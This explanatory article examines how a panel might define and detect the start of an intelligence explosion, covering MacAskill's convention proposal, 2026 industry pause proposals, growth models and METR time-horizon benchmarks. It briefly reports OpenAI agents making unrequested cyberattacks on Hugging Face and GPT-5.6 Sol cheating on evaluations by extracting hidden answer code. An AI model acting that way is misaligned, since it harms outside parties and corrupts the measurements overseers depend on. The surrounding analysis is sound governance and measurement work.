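# How to define the start of an intelligence explosion: benchmarks, investment and economic data, and expert panels

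## What is an intelligence explosion, and why would anyone fix its starting point in advance?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) in which AI systems do much of the improving, so that years of advances arrive within months or less. Building AI systems involves writing programs, designing experiments and interpreting results. If AI systems can do that work, each generation can help build the next. Researchers disagree about whether this will produce an explosion and how fast one would be. In 2026, the debate expanded to include the more practical question of at what point governments and companies should agree that an explosion has begun.

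### Good's argument and the feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in a 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

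Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". It gives a reason to expect that machines could keep improving without human designers, but not that the improvement would speed up. If each advance is harder to find than the last, machines could keep designing better successors at an ever slower pace. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether research capacity grows faster than the problems get harder. Good also began with a machine that already outperforms everyone at every intellectual task, so his explosion has an obvious starting date, the day that machine is switched on. But real AI systems have taken over the work of AI research in pieces, doing some of it very well while remaining poor at the rest.

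*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, shows how uneven AI's ability to build AI can be. It divides the building of a leading model into engineering (writing code, setting up computing infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding which ideas to try next). It reports that Claude could at the time find its own method for an underspecified engineering problem, and could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that people were still much better at choosing goals.

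A company trains a model, and its staff use the model to write code, run experiments and search for better training methods. This makes the next model arrive sooner, or turn out more capable, than it would with human effort alone. That model takes over a larger share of the work, and the cycle repeats. AI companies call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI. In its most extreme form, a system designs and trains its own successor with no human help.

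Each round is not guaranteed to be quicker than the one before. Anthropic points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If coding takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the team works only twice as fast, because the other half of the work remains. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when its models began to write more code than its staff could comfortably review. The company also says the trend could stall if research judgement does not improve with more data and computing power, or if chips and electricity run short. It considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve. That is decent evidence about the recent past, but it is weaker for abilities that nobody has learned to measure.

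The speed and limits of an intelligence explosion also depend on what the AI systems improve. In a software-driven explosion, they find better algorithms, training methods and data, and use them on existing chips. A company can deploy a better algorithm across its data centres almost at once, so a round of the loop might take weeks or months. In a hardware-driven explosion, AI systems design better chips or, with the help of robots, build more chip factories and power plants. These rounds take longer because new chip designs must be manufactured and a new factory takes years to build with present methods. But a software-driven explosion might stall because a fixed stock of chips limits the experiments AI systems can run. A growing stock of chips would relax that limit.

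The difference matters for detecting the start. A hardware-driven explosion would show up in construction, trade and energy figures, but a software-driven one could be well under way inside one or two companies before any economic statistic changed.

### MacAskill's proposal

If AI takes over AI research piece by piece, an intelligence explosion has no natural start date, so anyone who wants one has to choose it. In early 2026 William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposed fixing the starting point in advance. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* lists the piece under 26 January as "A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion". It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, on 4 February as *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (2026). It is part of a series on a possible international project to build artificial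 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Forethought describes the convention as a plan that could make such a project more likely and that seems desirable in its own right.

MacAskill uses "intelligence explosion" broadly, to mean a period in which AI speeds up technological development in general, including AI development, by about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. The narrower sense, in which AI progress itself accelerates, is more useful for defining the start, because that acceleration would probably come first and drive faster progress in other technologies.

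The plan starts by setting a threshold, a value or described state of affairs that counts as the beginning of the intelligence explosion. Technical benchmarks would serve as guidelines, and could include tests of AI capability, measures of AI investment and macroeconomic indicators. A panel of leading experts would make the final decision on whether the world had crossed the threshold. Because the benchmarks are only guidelines, the panel could declare a start while some indicators were still low, or decline to declare one when all of them were high.

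MacAskill gives no number for any of the three kinds of evidence, and he does not say who would appoint the experts or how large a majority they would need. He calls the note work in progress from a line of research he does not currently plan to pursue, and grants that a sketch this general might well fail once someone spelled out the details.

He thinks the threshold should come before the world faces a serious risk of AI systems seizing power or of another AI catastrophe. It should also come before one country has far more power than all the others, while conventional threats against the leader are still effective. These include stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), refusing to supply essential equipment and, at the extreme, nuclear retaliation. But it should come late enough that an explosion is clearly near, and possibly very near, within the time ordinary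 politicians plan for. By then AI systems should also be good enough to help people deliberate about what to do.

MacAskill says that the point marks the beginning of the explosion, but his conditions describe a good moment to stop and talk rather than the onset of an acceleration. His "late enough" condition requires only that an explosion be visibly close, and his "early enough" condition concerns the balance of power and the danger from AI, not how fast AI is improving. The best moment to talk might fall somewhat before the true start, if there is one, and a panel that saw its job as purely scientific could easily miss it. It is an open question whether any moment meets all the conditions at once.

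Crossing the threshold would trigger a one-month pause in the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems), which the United States would have promised in advance. During the pause, the United States would host a convention on how to govern what comes next. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused in a way outsiders could verify and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing model weights. MacAskill has mainly China and some European countries in mind. He expects that the United States would still make the decisions, much as it wrote almost all of the United Nations Charter while other countries joined partly as a reward for having been allies.

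The delegates would draft treaties on matters that have little or no regulation today, including limits on further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, the ownership of resources in space, the protection of democracy once a government no longer needs human soldiers and police, and the rights, if any, of digital beings. If a month proved too short, the convention could extend the pause.

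MacAskill's main reason for fixing a starting point in advance is political. A gradual process gives governments no particular day on which to act, and he thinks a declared start would give politicians a distinct event to respond to and civil society something to rally around. He cites no evidence from earlier cases, but his judgement is plausible, and it doesn't require a real jump in the underlying process. Similarly, a fixed voting age works better than arguing about each voter, even though no one believes that people acquire political judgement on their eighteenth birthday.

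MacAskill sees further advantages in agreeing on the point beforehand. The pause could begin as soon as the panel declared the threshold crossed, without weeks of negotiation. Think tanks and officials who knew that a convention was coming would have a reason to prepare for it. He also imagines machine-learning researchers forming a union whose members would continue working past the threshold only if the United States kept its promise.

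The alternative is to write the rules now, which MacAskill calls the most compelling major rival to his plan. He answers that negotiators at the threshold would have better AI help, a clearer view of how events were unfolding, and more colleagues who took the matter seriously. He adds that scheduling a convention would probably lead governments to write more regulation in advance, just as most of the drafting of a new constitution tends to happen before the convention meets. This is a fair reply to someone who would otherwise do nothing until the crisis, but it is less convincing against someone ready to legislate today, because a promised convention also gives a reluctant government an excuse to wait.

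A reader on the forum raised two worries. The panel might declare an explosion too early, because AI had met some benchmark when progress was plainly not exploding. Or the explosion might never come, and everyone would wait for it while the dangers of gradual AI progress built up. MacAskill's design partly addresses the first worry, since benchmarks only guide his panel and the experts can overrule them. It does little about the second, because if AI never crosses the threshold, nothing is triggered and ordinary regulation would have to deal with whatever harm built up.

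The same reader observed that most people, including world leaders, do not regard an intelligence explosion as inevitable. Many would therefore see such a treaty as a waste of time, though some governments might offer generous concessions because they believed they would never have to make them. This could help get the treaty signed, but it would hurt the plan later, when those governments had to honour their promises.

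### The calls of 2026

Over the rest of the year, the leading AI companies began to ask for parts of what MacAskill had sketched. Going by the companies' own summaries, none of their proposals sets a value that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion.

Anthropic was first to argue, in June, that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and it said it expected to use that option itself if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described the aim as preparing for a coordinated slowdown in case models start to build their own successors. Anthropic thinks a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it specified none of the three. MacAskill's sketch makes the panel the adjudicator and ends the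 pause at the close of the month unless the convention extends it. He says little more than Anthropic about the trigger, listing three kinds of evidence but no threshold values.

OpenAI came closer to describing a milestone. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Either description could serve as a threshold, but OpenAI presents them as goals for its own research and relied on its own measurements to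 judge that it had met the first.

Kahn reports that on the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Pachocki also wanted governments to make the companies' voluntary safety frameworks mandatory. OpenAI supports mandatory national regulation in the United States, and its blueprint for such rules includes shared measures for tracking progress toward recursive self-improvement. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* made a similar case for common international measurements and incident-reporting procedures. A panel like MacAskill's could use such measurements, but someone would still have to decide which reading marked the start of an intelligence explosion.

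Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the best-known of these appeals in the same month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, against the company Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

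- outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier company;
- agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress;
- an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

A limit on a rate presupposes a way to measure the rate, and the outline of the plan does not offer one.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was less impressed and asked whether the industry should police itself at all, given that Amodei's own company was winning the race at the time. The same doubt applies to declaring a starting point, because a company that would have to halt work at the threshold is poorly placed to judge whether its models have crossed it. This is a good argument for a panel whose members the companies do not choose.

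By the end of November the White House had taken up the subject. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. He also welcomes the administration's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Evaluators and a hotline can both operate without a declared starting point, though the information they provide would be useful to a panel that had to declare one.

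In that second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei also objects to treating recursive self-improvement as either present or absent, in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code for filtering data. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor, and that successor another, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei writes that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to in the near future, and he wants "a principled way to draw a line somewhere between these extremes".

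His candidate is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The rule would apply to one model after another, so nobody would have to declare that an explosion had begun. A regulator would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, which is a smaller version of the same problem. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, for each model that "advances the frontier". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demands.

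Amodei does not want the kind of pause MacAskill has in mind. In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. MacAskill had anticipated this objection. He assumes that the United States leads its rivals by well over a month, so it would still be ahead after a one-month pause. Unlike Amodei, Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. His plan does not require identifying the start of an intelligence explosion.

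Lifland also estimated the effects of various delays. In his group's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would push back the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Anthropic's 14-day period, kept up throughout, would push it back by about two weeks. Anthropic had also put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks while its other research went on. In the model, that postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland suspects that this is slightly too low. These medians come from wide distributions and shouldn't be read as exact figures. Still, the small effect of postponing training matters for MacAskill's plan, which asks for a month without "frontier AI development". If that phrase covered training runs but not research, the convention might gain far less than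 a month.

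## What exactly would have to change for it to count as begun?

Before a panel can judge whether an intelligence explosion has begun, its members have to agree on what would count as one, and researchers do not agree. In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, point out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that needs no humans. They gave up using it as a technical term. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) keeps to the familiar definition of an intelligence explosion as years of advances compressed into months or less. Its 22 authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, concede in an endnote that making the definition precise is "tricky" and remains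 a task for future work.

The choice matters a great deal, because the definitions in use put the start anywhere from ten years ago to never.

### Rival definitions

The loosest definition counts any feedback from AI to AI research. By this definition, the intelligence explosion began long ago. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites a 2016 project that used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks. The definition is too broad to be useful as a trigger. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, remark that it could cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity.

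A much stricter definition puts the start at full automation of AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, treat this as the critical threshold and describe systems that could handle the entire development cycle, from choosing questions to training the next model. Full automation can itself be defined in several ways. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collects definitions from 1965 onwards, including three milestones from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. At "adequacy", AI systems can just barely keep the work going without people. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up. A laboratory could pass adequacy long before it reached supremacy. It could also still employ researchers, because of regulation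 or habit, after its systems were able to do everything.

Full automation also concerns who does the work, not how fast it goes. The models of Cunningham and colleagues show that full automation need not bring rapid progress, contrary to what Good assumed. Progress can also accelerate sharply while people still do part of the research.

The everyday meaning of "explosion" is closer to a set multiple of the earlier pace. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes several years of progress squeezed into one, which means a factor of two or more. Chan and colleagues describe years of progress squeezed into months, which suggests a factor nearer ten. Either multiple also needs a baseline. Comparing this year's pace with an earlier year's would credit AI with the effects of buying more chips. Comparing it with the pace AI research would have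 had without AI help avoids that problem, but nobody can observe that pace.

The definition also has to refer to the proportional growth rate of a named quantity, because whether progress has sped up can depend on the scale of measurement. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. Ratings are logarithmic, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Progress therefore appears to accelerate when measured by the odds but not by the ratings. Similarly, if software efficiency doubles at a steady rate of once every 4.5 months, the absolute gain per month doubles every 4.5 months too. If "twice the earlier pace" referred to absolute gains, ordinary progress would meet that threshold within half a year.

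One could avoid choosing a multiple by looking at the shape of growth instead. Under exponential growth every doubling takes equally long; growth is faster than exponential when the doublings keep getting shorter. But this too depends on the scale, and it is silent about the cause, since a spending spree on chips could shorten the doublings for a while. The extreme version, which Cunningham and colleagues adopt in their glossary, reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. That is a property of an equation, and no panel could ever watch it happen. (Some economists use growth in world output instead, which would date the effects of an explosion rather than its start.)

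### Self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues prefer a definition that isolates the cause of acceleration. They count acceleration as self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to make AI progress speed up, even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs do not grow.

To test for it, they measure each link in the feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. They multiply three elasticities: the return to research effort, the response of effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates. They put the return to research effort at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch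 AI computes from many benchmarks, and estimate that its response to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5. For progress to accelerate, the response of effort to capability must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one more ECI point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

They estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point, but the authors think fourfold is very likely too high.

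This is a useful first attempt, but the average could hide a crossing of the threshold. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 19% a point, well above the threshold, but the average would still be 9%. The authors think the figure has been rising. The estimate of the return to research is also shaky, because it comes from data that predate the surge in AI-run research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

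The condition may also be met only temporarily. AI may be good at improving only some parts of the process, which produces what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If low-level chip code runs at 50% of its possible efficiency, AI can double its speed only once. An acceleration could also be limited to tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as optimising code and proving theorems, while progress elsewhere continued as before. Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion. As a threshold, it therefore marks the earliest point at which such an explosion could begin, and a panel that used it would have to accept some false starts.

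### The returns to research effort

For the period after full automation there is a simpler test, which Chan and colleagues derive from a standard economic model of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, t is time, and dA/dt is the rate at which software quality improves. E is effective research labour, the amount of research work that people or AI systems supply. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much output rises with labour, so at λ = 1, doubling labour doubles output. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. When β is positive, each further percentage gain in A takes more work than the last.

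Once AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour depends on the quality of the software. If a company halves the compute needed to run an automated researcher, it can run twice as many on the same chips. So E = kA, where k is a constant. Some improvements make AI systems more capable instead of cheaper to run, and for these the authors assume the same proportion while admitting that the assumption is questionable. Putting kA in place of E gives

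dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ.

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). As A rises, this rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, are defined as λ/β, so progress accelerates when r > 1. When r = 1, growth is exponential.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals that Chan and colleagues quote are very wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only one lies entirely above 1, so the data suggest acceleration but don't establish it. The estimates could be too high, because AI companies were buying compute rapidly throughout the period and some of the gains credited to better software may have come from more chips. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training,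 which would make them too low.

### From the formula to a date

Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β = 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. A tenfold pace requires about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months for the first doubling, from recent estimates of how fast software improvements raise training efficiency, and add up nine doublings:

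4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

They stop at the tenfold figure, but the same equation gives a date for any multiple. In its continuous form, the pace reaches m times its starting value after about 19 × (1 − 1/m) months, where 19 is 4.5 / (1 − 2^−0.39), the month in which the pace becomes infinite. The pace doubles after 9.5 months, triples after 12.7 and reaches ten times its starting value after 17. This extension is calculated from their numbers, not reported by them, and assumes full automation at month zero and no compute bottleneck.

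Even people who agreed on all the facts could therefore date the start to month zero (full automation), month 10 (a doubled pace) or month 17 (a tenfold pace). The timing also depends on the inputs, so the next table repeats the calculation with other values, keeping the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | β | r | Months to 2× pace | Months to 3× pace | Months to 10× pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
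| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 9.5 | 12.7 | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 13 | 17 | 23 |
| 1.21 | 1.01 | 1.2 | 17 | 23 | 31 |
| 1.92 | 1.01 | 1.9 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

The second row is included because a λ of 1.40 is unusually high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply output by 2.6, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same delays the doubled pace by more than three months, so a panel that knows only r can tell whether to expect acceleration but not when the pace will double.

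Measurement also adds a delay. Suppose a panel averaged the pace over the previous six months to smooth out noise. With the original numbers, that average would not double until about month 12, when the true pace would already be nearly three times the starting one and the tenfold pace would be about five months away.

The model probably also starts too slowly. It sets the pace at month zero equal to today's, but Eth and Davidson argue that soon after full automation a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would jump at once. Chan and colleagues themselves estimate that one leading developer's current chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. If progress does jump, its pace might double on the day of full automation, or earlier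 as full automation approaches. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a reason to expect a smaller jump. Doubling the inputs can always double the output of goods, but a second research team adds little if it discovers the same thing as the first. A sudden increase in automated researchers might therefore achieve much less than their number suggests.

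### How long each round takes

Improvements feed back into research in rounds, but the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain fed back immediately. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can be singular, meaning that it approaches infinity as a fixed date nears.

Singular growth needs infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period, so the lengths of the rounds must approach zero fast enough that their total stays finite. For example, rounds lasting half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on all fit into one year. If every round takes at least some minimum time, however short, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and capability stays finite no matter how much each round adds. The gain per round matters little and can even shrink, as long as the gains add up without limit.

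Ord thinks this highly unlikely because designing a better way of pretraining a model takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but improvements of that kind alone would soon run out. In the timing example, training time might become a limit from about month eight, when each doubling starts to take less than three months. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can now take three months or more, while the ninth doubling would take about 16 days. Progress could keep to that schedule only if each run brought several doublings, runs became much shorter, or companies kept improving existing models instead of training new ones. Eth and Davidson consider such workarounds plausible, since more efficient algorithms also shorten training.

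If the generation time does hit a floor, Ord expects progress to start out exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter, settle into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and finally level off. Growth would be faster than exponential only during the transition to machine speed. A panel that defined the explosion by the shape of growth could look at the machine-speed phase, see steady exponential growth, and conclude that no explosion was happening, even though progress was at its fastest. A panel that defined it as a multiple of the earlier pace would recognize the explosion. Ord stresses that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would already bring many of the dangers.

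This is a strong argument against defining the explosion as a path to infinity, but it barely affects a definition based on pace. It does make the start harder to date. If capability rises in steps several months apart, one large step may be luck, so a panel would need to see two or three to tell whether the pace had changed.

Ord also concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion in this sense from a limited stretch of data without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, because whether growth is singular depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress. A product of elasticities above 1 is only some evidence for such an explosion. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which a panel would need under almost any definition.

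### Whether compute runs short

Even if the rounds are short, a fixed stock of chips may slow research by limiting the number of experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines this using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce compute, such as through more careful choice of experiments. If it is below 1, a shortage of either limits how much the other can contribute.

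In their model, the condition is still r > 1 if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, a software-driven explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024, as wages and compute prices changed. When they measured compute as raw computing power, they got 2.58, which makes an explosion possible. When they measured it as the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour without extra experiments achieves nothing. Raw compute had become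 much cheaper relative to researchers, while a frontier-sized experiment had become more expensive. They had only 27 yearly observations and had to assume that research compute was always one-third of training compute. The dispute is over whether small experiments reveal what works in large models, and these data are not enough to settle it.

The case σ = 1 lies between the two results, and there r shrinks in proportion to labour's share of research. With compute's share at about two-thirds, Ho and Whitfill find that effective returns fall roughly threefold, to below 1. Even their highest central estimate, 1.9, would drop to about 0.6, and the dates in the table would never arrive through software alone.

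A bottleneck can allow a large acceleration before it binds. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a standard formula with σ at about 0.83. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30 at most. That is not an explosion under Whitfill and Wu's definition, which requires explosive growth in algorithm quality, but it could be one under a threshold of ten times the earlier pace. If σ were close to zero, the maximum speedup would be so small that it would cross hardly any threshold based on pace.

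If compute is the bottleneck, AI may also help pay for more of it. Cunningham and colleagues model an economic feedback loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, and the revenue buys chips and data that make the next systems more capable. This loop is slower than the software loop, but it can make progress accelerate when the software loop alone would not. Before looking at any data, a panel would have to decide whether chips bought with AI's earnings are an outside input, because that determines whether the acceleration counts as self-sustaining.

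## Can technical benchmarks show that it has started?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A panel could use one to check whether AI can now do something it could not do before, or whether scores are rising faster than they used to. It would check for a new ability if it dates the start to full automation, and for faster growth in scores if it dates the start to a doubled or tenfold pace of progress. Faster growth is much harder to measure because it requires scoring several models, released over time, on one scale.

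### How long a task AI can finish

The most closely watched measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

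p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/s). With s = 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take humans up to three hours.

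The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run, and agents usually finish much faster than people. It also doesn't cleanly divide the tasks a model can do from those it can't. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of a new hire's work than of an experienced employee's.

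The slope is usually given as a doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, compares an old suite of 170 tasks with a new one of 228:

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for the earliest models) |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

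For models from 2023 onwards, measured progress is about a quarter faster on METR's new task suite than on the old one, though the models tested are mostly the same. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A panel that declared a start when the slope passed a threshold would have to check that the tasks had not changed, but METR has to keep changing them because they become too easy for newer models.

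The doubling time also shortens in the more recent periods, from 196 days to 89. That would mean progress is more than twice as fast as before, but some of the apparent speed-up may come from the scale used to measure difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. He found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. METR estimates a horizon of about five minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later. Models therefore crossed most of this easier range during the period when progress seemed to speed up.

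Errors in the human times affect the slope of the trend less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the growth rate, but it does affect when a level trigger is met. If METR reported a 40-hour horizon, the true figure could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that shifts the crossing date by more than four months either way. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the slope, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

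### Running out of hard tasks

To find the point where success drops to one half, METR needs tasks that models fail. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March she considered that much too conservative. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

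The reading for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, was worse. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That method is sensible for judging a single model, but a panel looking for a break in the trend could not use it, because it assumes that the trend has held.

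On 20 November METR published a new suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main results: GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the time horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new horizon is far above Cotra's January forecast, but it is doubling no faster than the 89 days METR had measured for models since 2024. The two doubling times are only loosely comparable because the tasks changed.

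Scores on other tests are also at or near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. These scores show how well Astra performs, but the next model cannot do noticeably better, so the tests can no longer show how fast models are improving. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for Astra's time horizon on tasks that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had expected this horizon to exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra is also close to the limit of what that set of tasks can measure.

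Harder tests cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that 50 new 32-hour tasks, with two people timed on each, would require at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. Time may be a bigger problem than money. Three doublings from a 40-hour horizon would bring it to 320 hours, and a person needs eight working weeks to complete one task of that length. If the pace of progress doubled, the horizon would double again in about eight weeks. Test-makers could prepare tasks well ahead, but they would have to guess how far ahead was enough.

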